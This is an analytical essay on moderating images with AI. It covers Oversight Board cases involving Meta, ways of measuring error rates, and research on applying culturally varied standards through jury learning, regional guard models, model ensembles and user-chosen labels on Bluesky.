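| Case | Picture | Rule that Meta applied | What software did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Napalm photograph, 2016 | A naked girl fleeing an attack in Vietnam | Nudity | Its part in the first removal is unclear | Facebook restored it after protests |
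| Breast cancer symptoms, 2020 | Photographs of breasts, some with visible nipples | Nudity | A classifier led to automatic removal | Facebook restored it after the Oversight Board chose the case |
| Wampum belt, 2021 | Indigenous artwork about abuse in residential schools | Hate speech | Software flagged it and a person removed it | Facebook restored it after the Board chose the case |
| Colombian police cartoon, 2022 | Policemen beating a man | Dangerous organisations | Matching software removed copies | The Board overturned the removal |
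| Gender identity and nudity, 2021–22 | A bare-chested couple with covered nipples | Sexual solicitation | Automated alerts and user reports led to repeated reviews | Instagram restored both posts after the Board chose the case |

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) explains that Meta must carry out the Board's decisions on individual posts but only has to respond to the Board's wider recommendations.

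### When the system misreads the image

The Pink October picture is the clearest example of a misreading, because the software failed to detect the words that qualified the picture for an exception. The Board objected that no person had checked the removal. It recommended that Meta tell users when software has removed a post, let them appeal to a person, and audit a sample of automated removals.

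A VLM that can read Portuguese and has the rule in its prompt would have a good chance of getting this case right. It would still have to apply the exception, and models often fail to do that in tests.

Adding human reviewers did not prevent the mistake in the wampum case. Wampum belts are a North American Indigenous art form that uses woven shell beads to form pictures and record stories. An artist posted a photograph of one in August 2021, soon after reports of unmarked graves at a former residential school for Indigenous children in Kamloops, Canada. The title, "Kill the Indian/Save the Man", referred to a slogan behind the forced assimilation of Indigenous children. In the caption, the artist explained the belt's images and wrote of wanting to raise awareness.

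Meta's software flagged the post as possible hate speech. One reviewer removed it and a second rejected the artist's appeal. The Board called the post a clear case of counter-speech, which quotes or refers to hateful language to oppose it. The slogan was hateful, but the rest of the post made the artist's purpose plain.

This error matters for Meta's new systems because Meta trained them partly on reviewers' past decisions. If those decisions included enough mistakes like this one, the models could learn to treat a quoted slogan as an attack. It would be a good idea to recheck old appeals about art and protest before using them for training.

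### When the rule is the problem

The napalm photograph, taken in 1972, was easy to interpret. It shows a nine-year-old girl, Kim Phuc, running naked down a road after a napalm attack. In 2016 the Norwegian writer Tom Egeland included it in a Facebook post about photographs that changed the history of war. Facebook removed the photograph, and later removed it from a post by Norway's prime minister, Erna Solberg, who was protesting the decision.

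Facebook at first defended removing the photograph, one of the most famous of the Vietnam War, by saying that it was hard to allow a picture of a naked child in one case and not in others. After an outcry led by the newspaper Aftenposten, it restored the photograph because of its historical importance. The reviewers had been correct that the picture showed a naked child. People disagreed with the rule, or at least with applying it to such a famous photograph.

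A more accurate classifier would have flagged the photograph with higher confidence. A model given an exception for historic photographs might have kept it up, but somebody would have had to write that exception and decide what counts as historic. A list of famous pictures would do little to help someone with an equally important photograph from a less famous war.

The case on gender identity involved both a mistake and a contested rule. A transgender and non-binary couple in the US shared two posts with pictures of themselves bare-chested, with their nipples covered, and captions about transgender healthcare. They were raising money for one partner's surgery to remove breast tissue. Meta removed both posts under its rule on sexual solicitation, apparently because they showed breasts alongside a link to the fundraiser. Neither post offered sex, and Meta later admitted both removals were errors.

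The Board also criticised the nudity policy, which treats male and female chests differently. To enforce it, a reviewer has to decide the sex of the person pictured, and the Board found the policy unclear for transgender, non-binary and intersex people. It asked Meta for criteria that don't discriminate by sex or gender. A VLM could easily have recognised that the captions were about surgery, which would have helped with the first mistake, but it would still have to guess people's sex from their pictures to apply the nudity policy. More accurate guesses would not satisfy someone who thinks the rule should not depend on sex at all.

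The Board's 2025 ruling on photographs of Indigenous women involved the same kind of dispute. Meta had correctly recognised bare breasts, but the Board found the ban disproportionate. The rulings suggest that better models will resolve some disputes over removals and leave others just as controversial.

### When one mistake becomes many

In the Colombian case, an image bank turned one reviewer's error into removals across Facebook. The Board recommended that Meta publish error rates for the banks and quickly recheck a banked image when many users successfully appeal its removal.

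Unlike a mistaken hash, which affects copies of one picture, a mistaken VLM can affect a whole kind of picture. If a model treats drawings of police violence as praise for violence, it may remove thousands of different cartoons on its first day. These errors may also be harder to notice. Appeals about the Colombian cartoon all pointed to one entry in a bank, while appeals about thousands of different cartoons might look unrelated until somebody sorted them by subject.

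Ordinary software faults can cause sudden errors too. Meta reports that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives during "a very brief period" in the last quarter of 2025. Meta doesn't say how many posts or what kinds of content were affected, so users can't tell whether the bug caused their own removals.

### Errors from the newer systems

The best-documented mistakes of 2026 involve accounts and their reach, so they are weak evidence about how newer models judge images. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Meta's AI was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that users often could appeal only through more AI. Yet in March, Meta had promised that people would play a key role in such appeals. A wrongful ban may also remove years of a user's pictures that broke no rule.

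Wallace describes two disputes during elections that autumn. On 17 October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. Meta's spokesman first blamed an unusually high rate of activity. The next day he said security software had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts in bursts, and had wrongly taken the account down. The cause was apparently suspicious behaviour on the network, not the content of a picture.

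In Brazil, President Lula da Silva's campaign accused Meta of restricting his posts and favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. It also complained that automatic translation had turned a comment calling Bolsonaro a future prisoner into one calling him a future president. A court ordered Meta to treat both candidates equally. Meta denied treating them unequally and blamed technical errors. Bolsonaro's campaign later said it had been treated unfairly too. These events show why fast human review matters during an election, but they don't show that a language model misapplied a rule or misread an image.

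Meta has also reportedly left harmful material up. Dupré says that Futurism, which published her article, found AI-generated videos of child abuse that stayed on Meta's platforms after users reported them. It's unclear from the article whether a language model reviewed those reports. If one did, the problem could lie in the model, the policy or the software that passes reports to the model, and only Meta's internal records could show which.

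### Why cases don't give an error rate

The Oversight Board overturned four of the first five Meta decisions it reviewed, but these cases weren't representative of Meta's decisions overall. Users had to know about a decision and care enough to contest it, and the Board then picked a few cases that raised important questions. Routine correct removals of pornography had almost no chance of being reviewed.

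The selection can also distort which errors seem common. Reporters are more likely to cover the removal of a prime minister's post than that of a teenager's holiday picture. Users also can't easily appeal when a platform reduces a picture's reach without telling them.

Still, an individual case can show which step failed and so suggest a remedy, which an average can't do. Better text recognition would have helped with the Pink October post, a check on the image bank would have helped the cartoonist's audience, and a change in the rule would have helped the people who shared the napalm photograph. Meta's overall precision reflects only whether each removal was right or wrong, and under a strict reading of the rule, removing the napalm photograph could count as right.

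To measure a rate, researchers need a random sample of decisions that includes the ones nobody appealed. Suppose that a platform wrongly removes 8% of the pictures it takes down in one language and 12% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance, they need roughly this many removals from each language:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.08 × 0.92 + 0.12 × 0.88) ÷ (0.12 − 0.08)² ≈ 880

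Reviewing 1,760 pictures would be a small job for a company that reported taking about 172 million actions in half a year to enforce its own rules on Facebook in the EU. The reviewers would need to come from the communities concerned and record whether they disagreed with the model's reading of the picture or with the rule. Measuring missed violations would take a separate, much larger sample of pictures that stayed up.

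### Opening the systems to outsiders

The Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, responded to Meta's March announcement in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They write that the new systems could reduce wrongful removals, give users better explanations and spare reviewers from disturbing material, but warn that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They want Meta to audit the models regularly and publish test results showing how they perform "across different cultures and conflict zones".

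On 1 October the Oversight Board opened an inquiry into moderation by language models. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board asks the public for evidence on how these models compare with classifiers and human reviewers, when a case should go to a person, and how well the models handle images and languages with little training data. It also asks how to test and audit the systems. The Board plans to turn the answers into guidance for all companies.

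The inquiry will draw on early, confidential access to Meta's new system. Outside researchers lack that access, which could help the Board find out whether a bad decision came from the model or from the rule. But confidentiality may prevent readers from checking the evidence behind the Board's conclusions. Meta also funds the Board, so favourable findings would be more convincing if the Board published error counts and explained how it produced them.

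The EFF argued in July that accountability has to keep pace with automated moderation. It had earlier helped write the Santa Clara Principles, voluntary standards for platforms. Under the 2021 version, companies should notify users, let them appeal, and disclose how accurate their automated systems are, including how accuracy varies by language and type of content. Meta could start by breaking down its 13% and 10% figures this way and saying who decided which verdicts were mistakes.

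## Trials of moderation by more than one standard

Error rates for each language and type of content would show which users a platform's standard serves badly, but the platform would still apply the same standard to every user. Researchers have tried several ways of applying more than one standard. Few of their trials used images, and those that did rarely included images that cultures judge differently.

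### Five ratings and four ways to decide

Suppose five groups, each living mostly in its own region, rate an image from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful). The group averages are 1, 1, 2, 5 and 5, and the platform counts a score of 3 or more as a violation.

| Method | Working | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 14 ÷ 5 = 2.8 | Stays up everywhere |
| Majority vote | Two groups of five object | Stays up everywhere |
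| Veto for the most affected group | That group gave it a 5 | Removed everywhere |
| Separate regional rules | Each region follows its own group | Removed in two regions, stays up in three |

The mean and the majority vote can also disagree. If the first two groups had rated the image 2, the mean would be 3.2 and the platform would remove it, although three of the five groups would still accept it. Weighting each group by its number of users can also change the result. If the two groups that object each had a quarter of the users and the other three had a sixth each, the original ratings would also average 3.2.

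Who holds the veto depends on whom the image affects most, which the ratings don't record. If the image is a caricature of the fifth group, that group can have it removed. If it is the cousin's photograph of the bare-breasted dancer, and the dancer's community is the first group, the veto belongs to people who see nothing wrong with the picture, so it stays up.

Regional rules let each group decide what is allowed in its own region. But members of the fifth group who live in the first three regions would still come across the caricature.

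People within each of the five groups may also disagree without the group's number showing it. The third group's 2 could be the average of three ratings of 1 and one of 5.

### Predicting the votes instead of the winner

Developers can train a model to predict how raters will split rather than what the majority will answer. EXIST, a yearly competition in detecting sexism, scores systems on both tasks. Its 2026 round used 5,037 memes in English and Spanish.

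People disagree a lot about such memes. Six annotators judged each training meme in the 2025 round. *Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion for Sexism Detection in Memes* (2026) reports that their agreement was 0.28 on whether a meme was sexist and 0.10 on whether it showed misogyny or non-sexual violence. Because of this disagreement, the researchers looked for a "more objective signal" in viewers' brain activity, gaze and heart rate.

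Fasulo, Gravina and colleagues (2026), in *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026*, found that the brain recordings did not separate the memes most annotators called sexist from the rest. They used only linear methods, so a subtler pattern may exist. Even a clear signal would show only how one viewer reacted, and a platform would still have to decide whose reactions should count.

The team therefore predicted the votes. A Google model turns each meme into a vector of 768 numbers, and a small network uses the vector to predict the share of annotators who would call the meme sexist. Training penalises the network by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

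penalty = Σ p(i) × ln(p(i) ÷ q(i))

Here p(i) is the share of annotators who chose answer i, and q(i) is the share the network predicted. If four of six annotators call a meme sexist, a prediction of 67% incurs no penalty, 90% a penalty of 0.20 and 99% a penalty of 0.91. If the network were trained on the majority's answer alone, the correct prediction would be 100%.

The network also predicts whether a meme promotes sexism or shows it to condemn it. If it gives an 80% probability that a meme does either, and a 75% probability that such a meme promotes sexism, the combined probabilities are 60% for "promotes", 20% for "condemns" and 20% for "not sexist". A platform could use the "condemns" probability to protect posts like the picture of the wampum belt, which quoted a hateful slogan to oppose it.

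On whether memes were sexist, the team's best entry ranked fourth at predicting how the votes would split but fourteenth at giving a yes-or-no answer. On the kinds of sexism, it ranked first at predicting the split and eighth at giving definite answers. The team used a fixed threshold of 0.5, and tuning it would probably have helped. Still, a platform that has to remove a meme or leave it up can't assume that the system that best predicts the split will also make the best decisions.

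Six votes also give only a rough estimate of public opinion. If the public were evenly divided about a meme, six random people would split three to three only 31% of the time. And the share of votes doesn't show who objected.

One alternative is to predict each person's rating. In *PluriHarms* (2026), a text-only study with American raters, personalised predictions of harm ratings were significantly more accurate than predictions based on a consensus.

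### A jury of simulated raters

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, turned individual predictions into a way of making decisions, though only for text. They used 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people had rated from 0 to 4 for toxicity, with five ratings per comment. The system works in three steps:

1. The platform allocates 12 seats by characteristics in the data, such as six women and six men.
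2. Software randomly picks raters who fit the seats and predicts the score each would give a new comment. It combines what it has learned about the comment, the person and the person's groups, much as a film service predicts what a subscriber will like.
3. It averages the 12 scores, repeats this with 100 juries and takes the median result.

The predictions for individual raters were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. A version given each rater's groups but not their identity was off by 0.81. Group membership therefore accounted for less than a third of the improvement, and the rest came from learning how particular people rate. Among racial groups, average error fell most for Black raters, from 1.12 to 0.65.

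The researchers then asked 18 moderators from sites such as Discord and Reddit to choose juries. The share of non-White members in the 16 usable juries was 2.9 times that in the original data, and the juries changed an average of 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions. Most of the changes were on comments the raters disagreed about. But the juries ran on a different model from the standard classifier, which could explain some of the changes. A jury with the same make-up as the original raters would have been a better comparison. The researchers also didn't test whether users thought the new decisions were better.

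The allocation of seats can decide a case. Suppose the jury in the five-group example has three members from each of the first two groups and two from each of the others, and each member votes their group's average. The jury's mean is 2.5, so the image stays up. If the first two groups each lose a seat and the last two each gain one, the mean rises to 3.2 and the image comes down. The software can find the smallest change that would reverse a decision, which would help anyone who wants to challenge the jury.

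A platform could also choose a racist jury. Gordon and colleagues accept this but note that an ordinary classifier also reflects a particular group of people, whom nobody deliberately chose. In their data, 74% of that group was White. They want platforms to publish the make-up of their juries so that users can object to it. This would help only if platforms have to answer the objections. Gordon and colleagues also warn that a platform might use a jury to avoid blame, and they insist that the platform remains responsible for the result.

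Modelling individuals partly answers the worry that a group's average hides its dissenters. The software shows where each juror stands within the group and how many of the sampled juries would have decided differently. This would matter for pictures too. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement within each group of DIVE raters by the group's agreement with outsiders. For Black raters aged 18 to 27, the ratio was 1.39. For East Asian raters aged 44 and over, it was 0.83, which means they agreed with each other slightly less than with everyone else, so a single "East Asian view" would represent them badly. Chance could explain why their ratio was below 1.

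Simulated raters can also become stereotypes. Gordon and colleagues based their jurors on real people's ratings and checked the predictions against ratings left out of training. Many other simulations start with only a description of a person. For pictures from the Hateful Memes Challenge, *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) prompts a model to adopt a persona's "likely values, biases, worldview and sensitivity level". Unless the description includes some of that person's ratings, the model has to guess these traits from what it has learned about such people, and the guess may be a caricature. Demographic descriptions seemed to bring a model closer to DIVE's raters, but those prompts also explained the rating scale, which may account for some of the improvement.

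Real ratings don't remove the risk entirely. For someone who has rated few items, the software relies more on the ratings of similar people, which can erase that person's unusual views. Only 54 of the 11,262 raters in the test set were conservative Hispanic men, for example. The system does not fill seats when too few raters fit them, so the smallest minorities may get no simulated juror.

The method could work with images, since it needs only a vector for each item. DIVE would be a natural dataset to try it on because each rater judged about 50 pictures, although its 1,000 pictures are a small training set.

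### Guard models for a region

A platform can also train a guard model on examples from the region where the model will be used. For *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) adapted an English text dataset into eight other languages. One language model picked out the examples tied to a particular culture, and another rewrote them with local names, festivals, food and clothing. In the Indian version, a request for jokes about Jews could become a request for jokes about Sikhs. Four models then voted on whether each rewritten example was safe, and the researchers kept it only if the vote matched the original label. Google Translate produced the final translations.

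An earlier guard trained in English had an average F1 of 64.2% on a set of text-only multilingual tests. Training on plain translations raised this to 81.7%, and adding the cultural rewriting raised it to 82.8%. Covering more languages therefore helped far more than adapting the examples.

The filter may be one reason for the small gain. A sentence that is harmless in the US but insulting in Thailand should change label, and the researchers would then discard it. The model learns local versions of harms already in the English data, but few harms that exist in only one place. The filter has some justification, because a changed label may only mean that the rewriting went wrong, and people did not check each example. Sending the examples with changed labels to local reviewers would keep the most useful cases. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed taxonomy may miss harms specific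 to a culture.

*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA guard that uses the same text data and also accepts images. For the image examples, NVIDIA's annotators labelled material collected in English, and the company then translated the text into 12 languages, so the same annotators' verdicts apply in every language. The model averaged an F1 of 0.81 on two image benchmarks, against 0.68 for the next-best model, but neither benchmark tests cultural differences. The developers warn that it may "over-block some topics or communities" and miss harm in less represented cultures.

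In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) had a language model write text on 53 Southeast Asian topics from the viewpoint of invented residents of each country, instead of adapting English examples. Neighbouring countries can have different norms for the same festival. According to the researchers, people in Myanmar bathe Buddha statues at the start of Songkran, the new year festival, while Thais do so at the end and would find the earlier time inappropriate.

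To label each example, a model scored it ten times on a five-step scale from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). An average below 0.33 counts as safe, one above 0.66 as harmful, and anything in between as sensitive. An example with four scores of 0, four of 0.5 and two of 1 averages 0.4, so it is labeled sensitive. Averaging keeps some of the uncertainty that a majority vote would lose, but it measures one model's uncertainty, which may differ from how much people in the region disagree.

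SEA-Guard did better than existing guard models on text about Southeast Asian cultures. Although trained only on text, it also beat general models in six of seven comparisons on tests that combined images and text. Those tests were all in English, and none was designed around Southeast Asia. The result suggests that training on text can improve judgements about images, but it doesn't show that the model can recognise an image that is insulting in a local culture.

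A guard that follows local rules can also enforce censorship. The researchers count regional regulations as part of safety, and politics is one of their topics. Thai law punishes insults to the king with prison, so such a guard might flag a cartoon that many Thais would defend. Minorities are also at risk. The 32 native speakers who checked samples of the data were graduate students, and only two were Thai. Those two might know little about the customs of a small hill community.

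A platform can reduce these risks by using local knowledge to interpret a picture and a common rule to decide whether that meaning is a violation. For example, a regional model could identify a garland of shoes as a caste insult, and a global ban on such insults would then apply. Some evidence supports the first step. Regional knowledge raised a judge's harm scores for local scenes in *CuRSE-Bench*, and training on many countries' customs helped small models in *NORMVIZ*. The approach doesn't help when people agree on what a picture shows but disagree about the rule, as with the dance.

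### Combining models and sending disagreements to people

A large general model could cover most posts while small local models catch what it misses. *A Comparative Benchmark of a Moroccan Darija Toxicity Detection Model* (2025) proposes this for Moroccan Arabic. It reports that a small text-only model from the company Typica.ai was more accurate than moderation services from OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic. But Typica.ai was testing its own product, and the paper doesn't test the two kinds of model together.

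Wang and colleagues didn't either. They made a similar suggestion for memes after their specialised models did badly in distant languages. One of those models turns the picture into captions and judges only the text, so a local model of this kind can't recognise an insulting gesture if the caption leaves it out.

The benefit also depends on how the platform combines the verdicts. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pictures from a region violate the rules. A general model finds 60% of the violations and wrongly flags 2% of the acceptable pictures. A local model finds 80% and wrongly flags 5%. If their errors are independent, the results are:

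| Rule | Violations found | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model alone | 60 | 198 | 23% |
| Local model alone | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Flag if either model does | 92 | 683 | 12% |
| Flag only if both do | 48 | 10 | 83% |

The platform could flag the 58 pictures that both models flag and send the 717 on which they disagree to human reviewers. If the reviewers were always right, the system would find 92 violations with 10 wrong flags. Real models share many mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

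In a text-only trial, *LLM-C3MOD*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2025) had three copies of GPT-4o judge 171 Korean comments, using notes on cultural background that GPT-4o had written from web searches. When all three agreed, their verdict was final, so any mistake they shared would stand. Otherwise the comment went to three graduate students, two from Indonesia and one from Germany, who received the same notes and decided by majority.

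Only 28 comments went to the students, and the system matched the Korean annotators' labels 78% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o alone. But 31 of the system's 38 errors were among the 143 unanimous verdicts, which no person had a chance to correct.

The students were right on 75% of their 28 comments. The paper compares this with 43% for GPT-4o, but that score came from the worst of the three copies. The separate GPT-4o baseline got 67% of the same comments right, so the students added only about two correct decisions over it. Most of the system's improvement came on comments the students never saw, probably because of the background notes.

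Unanimous verdicts were no more reliable when they came from different models. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 agreed with each other less often than three copies of GPT-4o did, but their unanimous verdicts were right only 72% of the time, compared with 75% for the three copies. A platform that uses this method should also have people review a random sample of unanimous verdicts, since checking only the disagreements would miss errors that all the models make.

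Disagreement between simulated groups could trigger reviews too. If a system sent an image to a person whenever group ratings differed by at least three points, it would send the one in the five-group example. The reviewer would then face the same choice as the platform, and a reviewer from the fifth group might remove an image that one from the first might leave up. Two researchers who settled disagreements between models on Bluesky posts often disagreed with each other, even though they had a written policy. The platform therefore has to say which rule the reviewer should apply and whether someone from the community pictured should take part.

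### Labels that users choose

Bluesky lets users choose among standards by subscribing to labelling services that other people run. Subscribers decide whether each label hides a post, adds a warning or has no effect. In the five-group example, members of the fifth group could subscribe to a service that hides the caricature wherever they live, which regional rules can't do.

The large tests of Bluesky's labels cover the company's own service, so they don't show how accurately these other services label pictures. Users also need a service to apply the label they expect. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* reports that Qwen3.5 often labelled adult content "porn" when Gemma 4 labelled it "sexual" or "figurative". Someone who hides "porn" but allows "sexual" would therefore see different pictures depending on which model the service used.

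A service can also be unfair to a minority, for example by labelling every picture of a transgender person "sexual". Its subscribers can leave, but the people it labels can't make them leave. The harm is smaller than if the whole platform used that label, at least while the service has few subscribers.

User-chosen labels, like other personal filters, help the person pictured least. If someone posts a photograph of the dance without the dancer's consent, and 30% of the 10,000 people who come across it subscribe to a service that hides it, 7,000 still see it.

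The platform would therefore still need a common rule to protect people who are pictured, and a complaints process open to people who have never used the service. The dancer would have to be able to request the photograph's removal without an account, and the platform would have to confirm that she is the woman in it without intruding further on her privacy.
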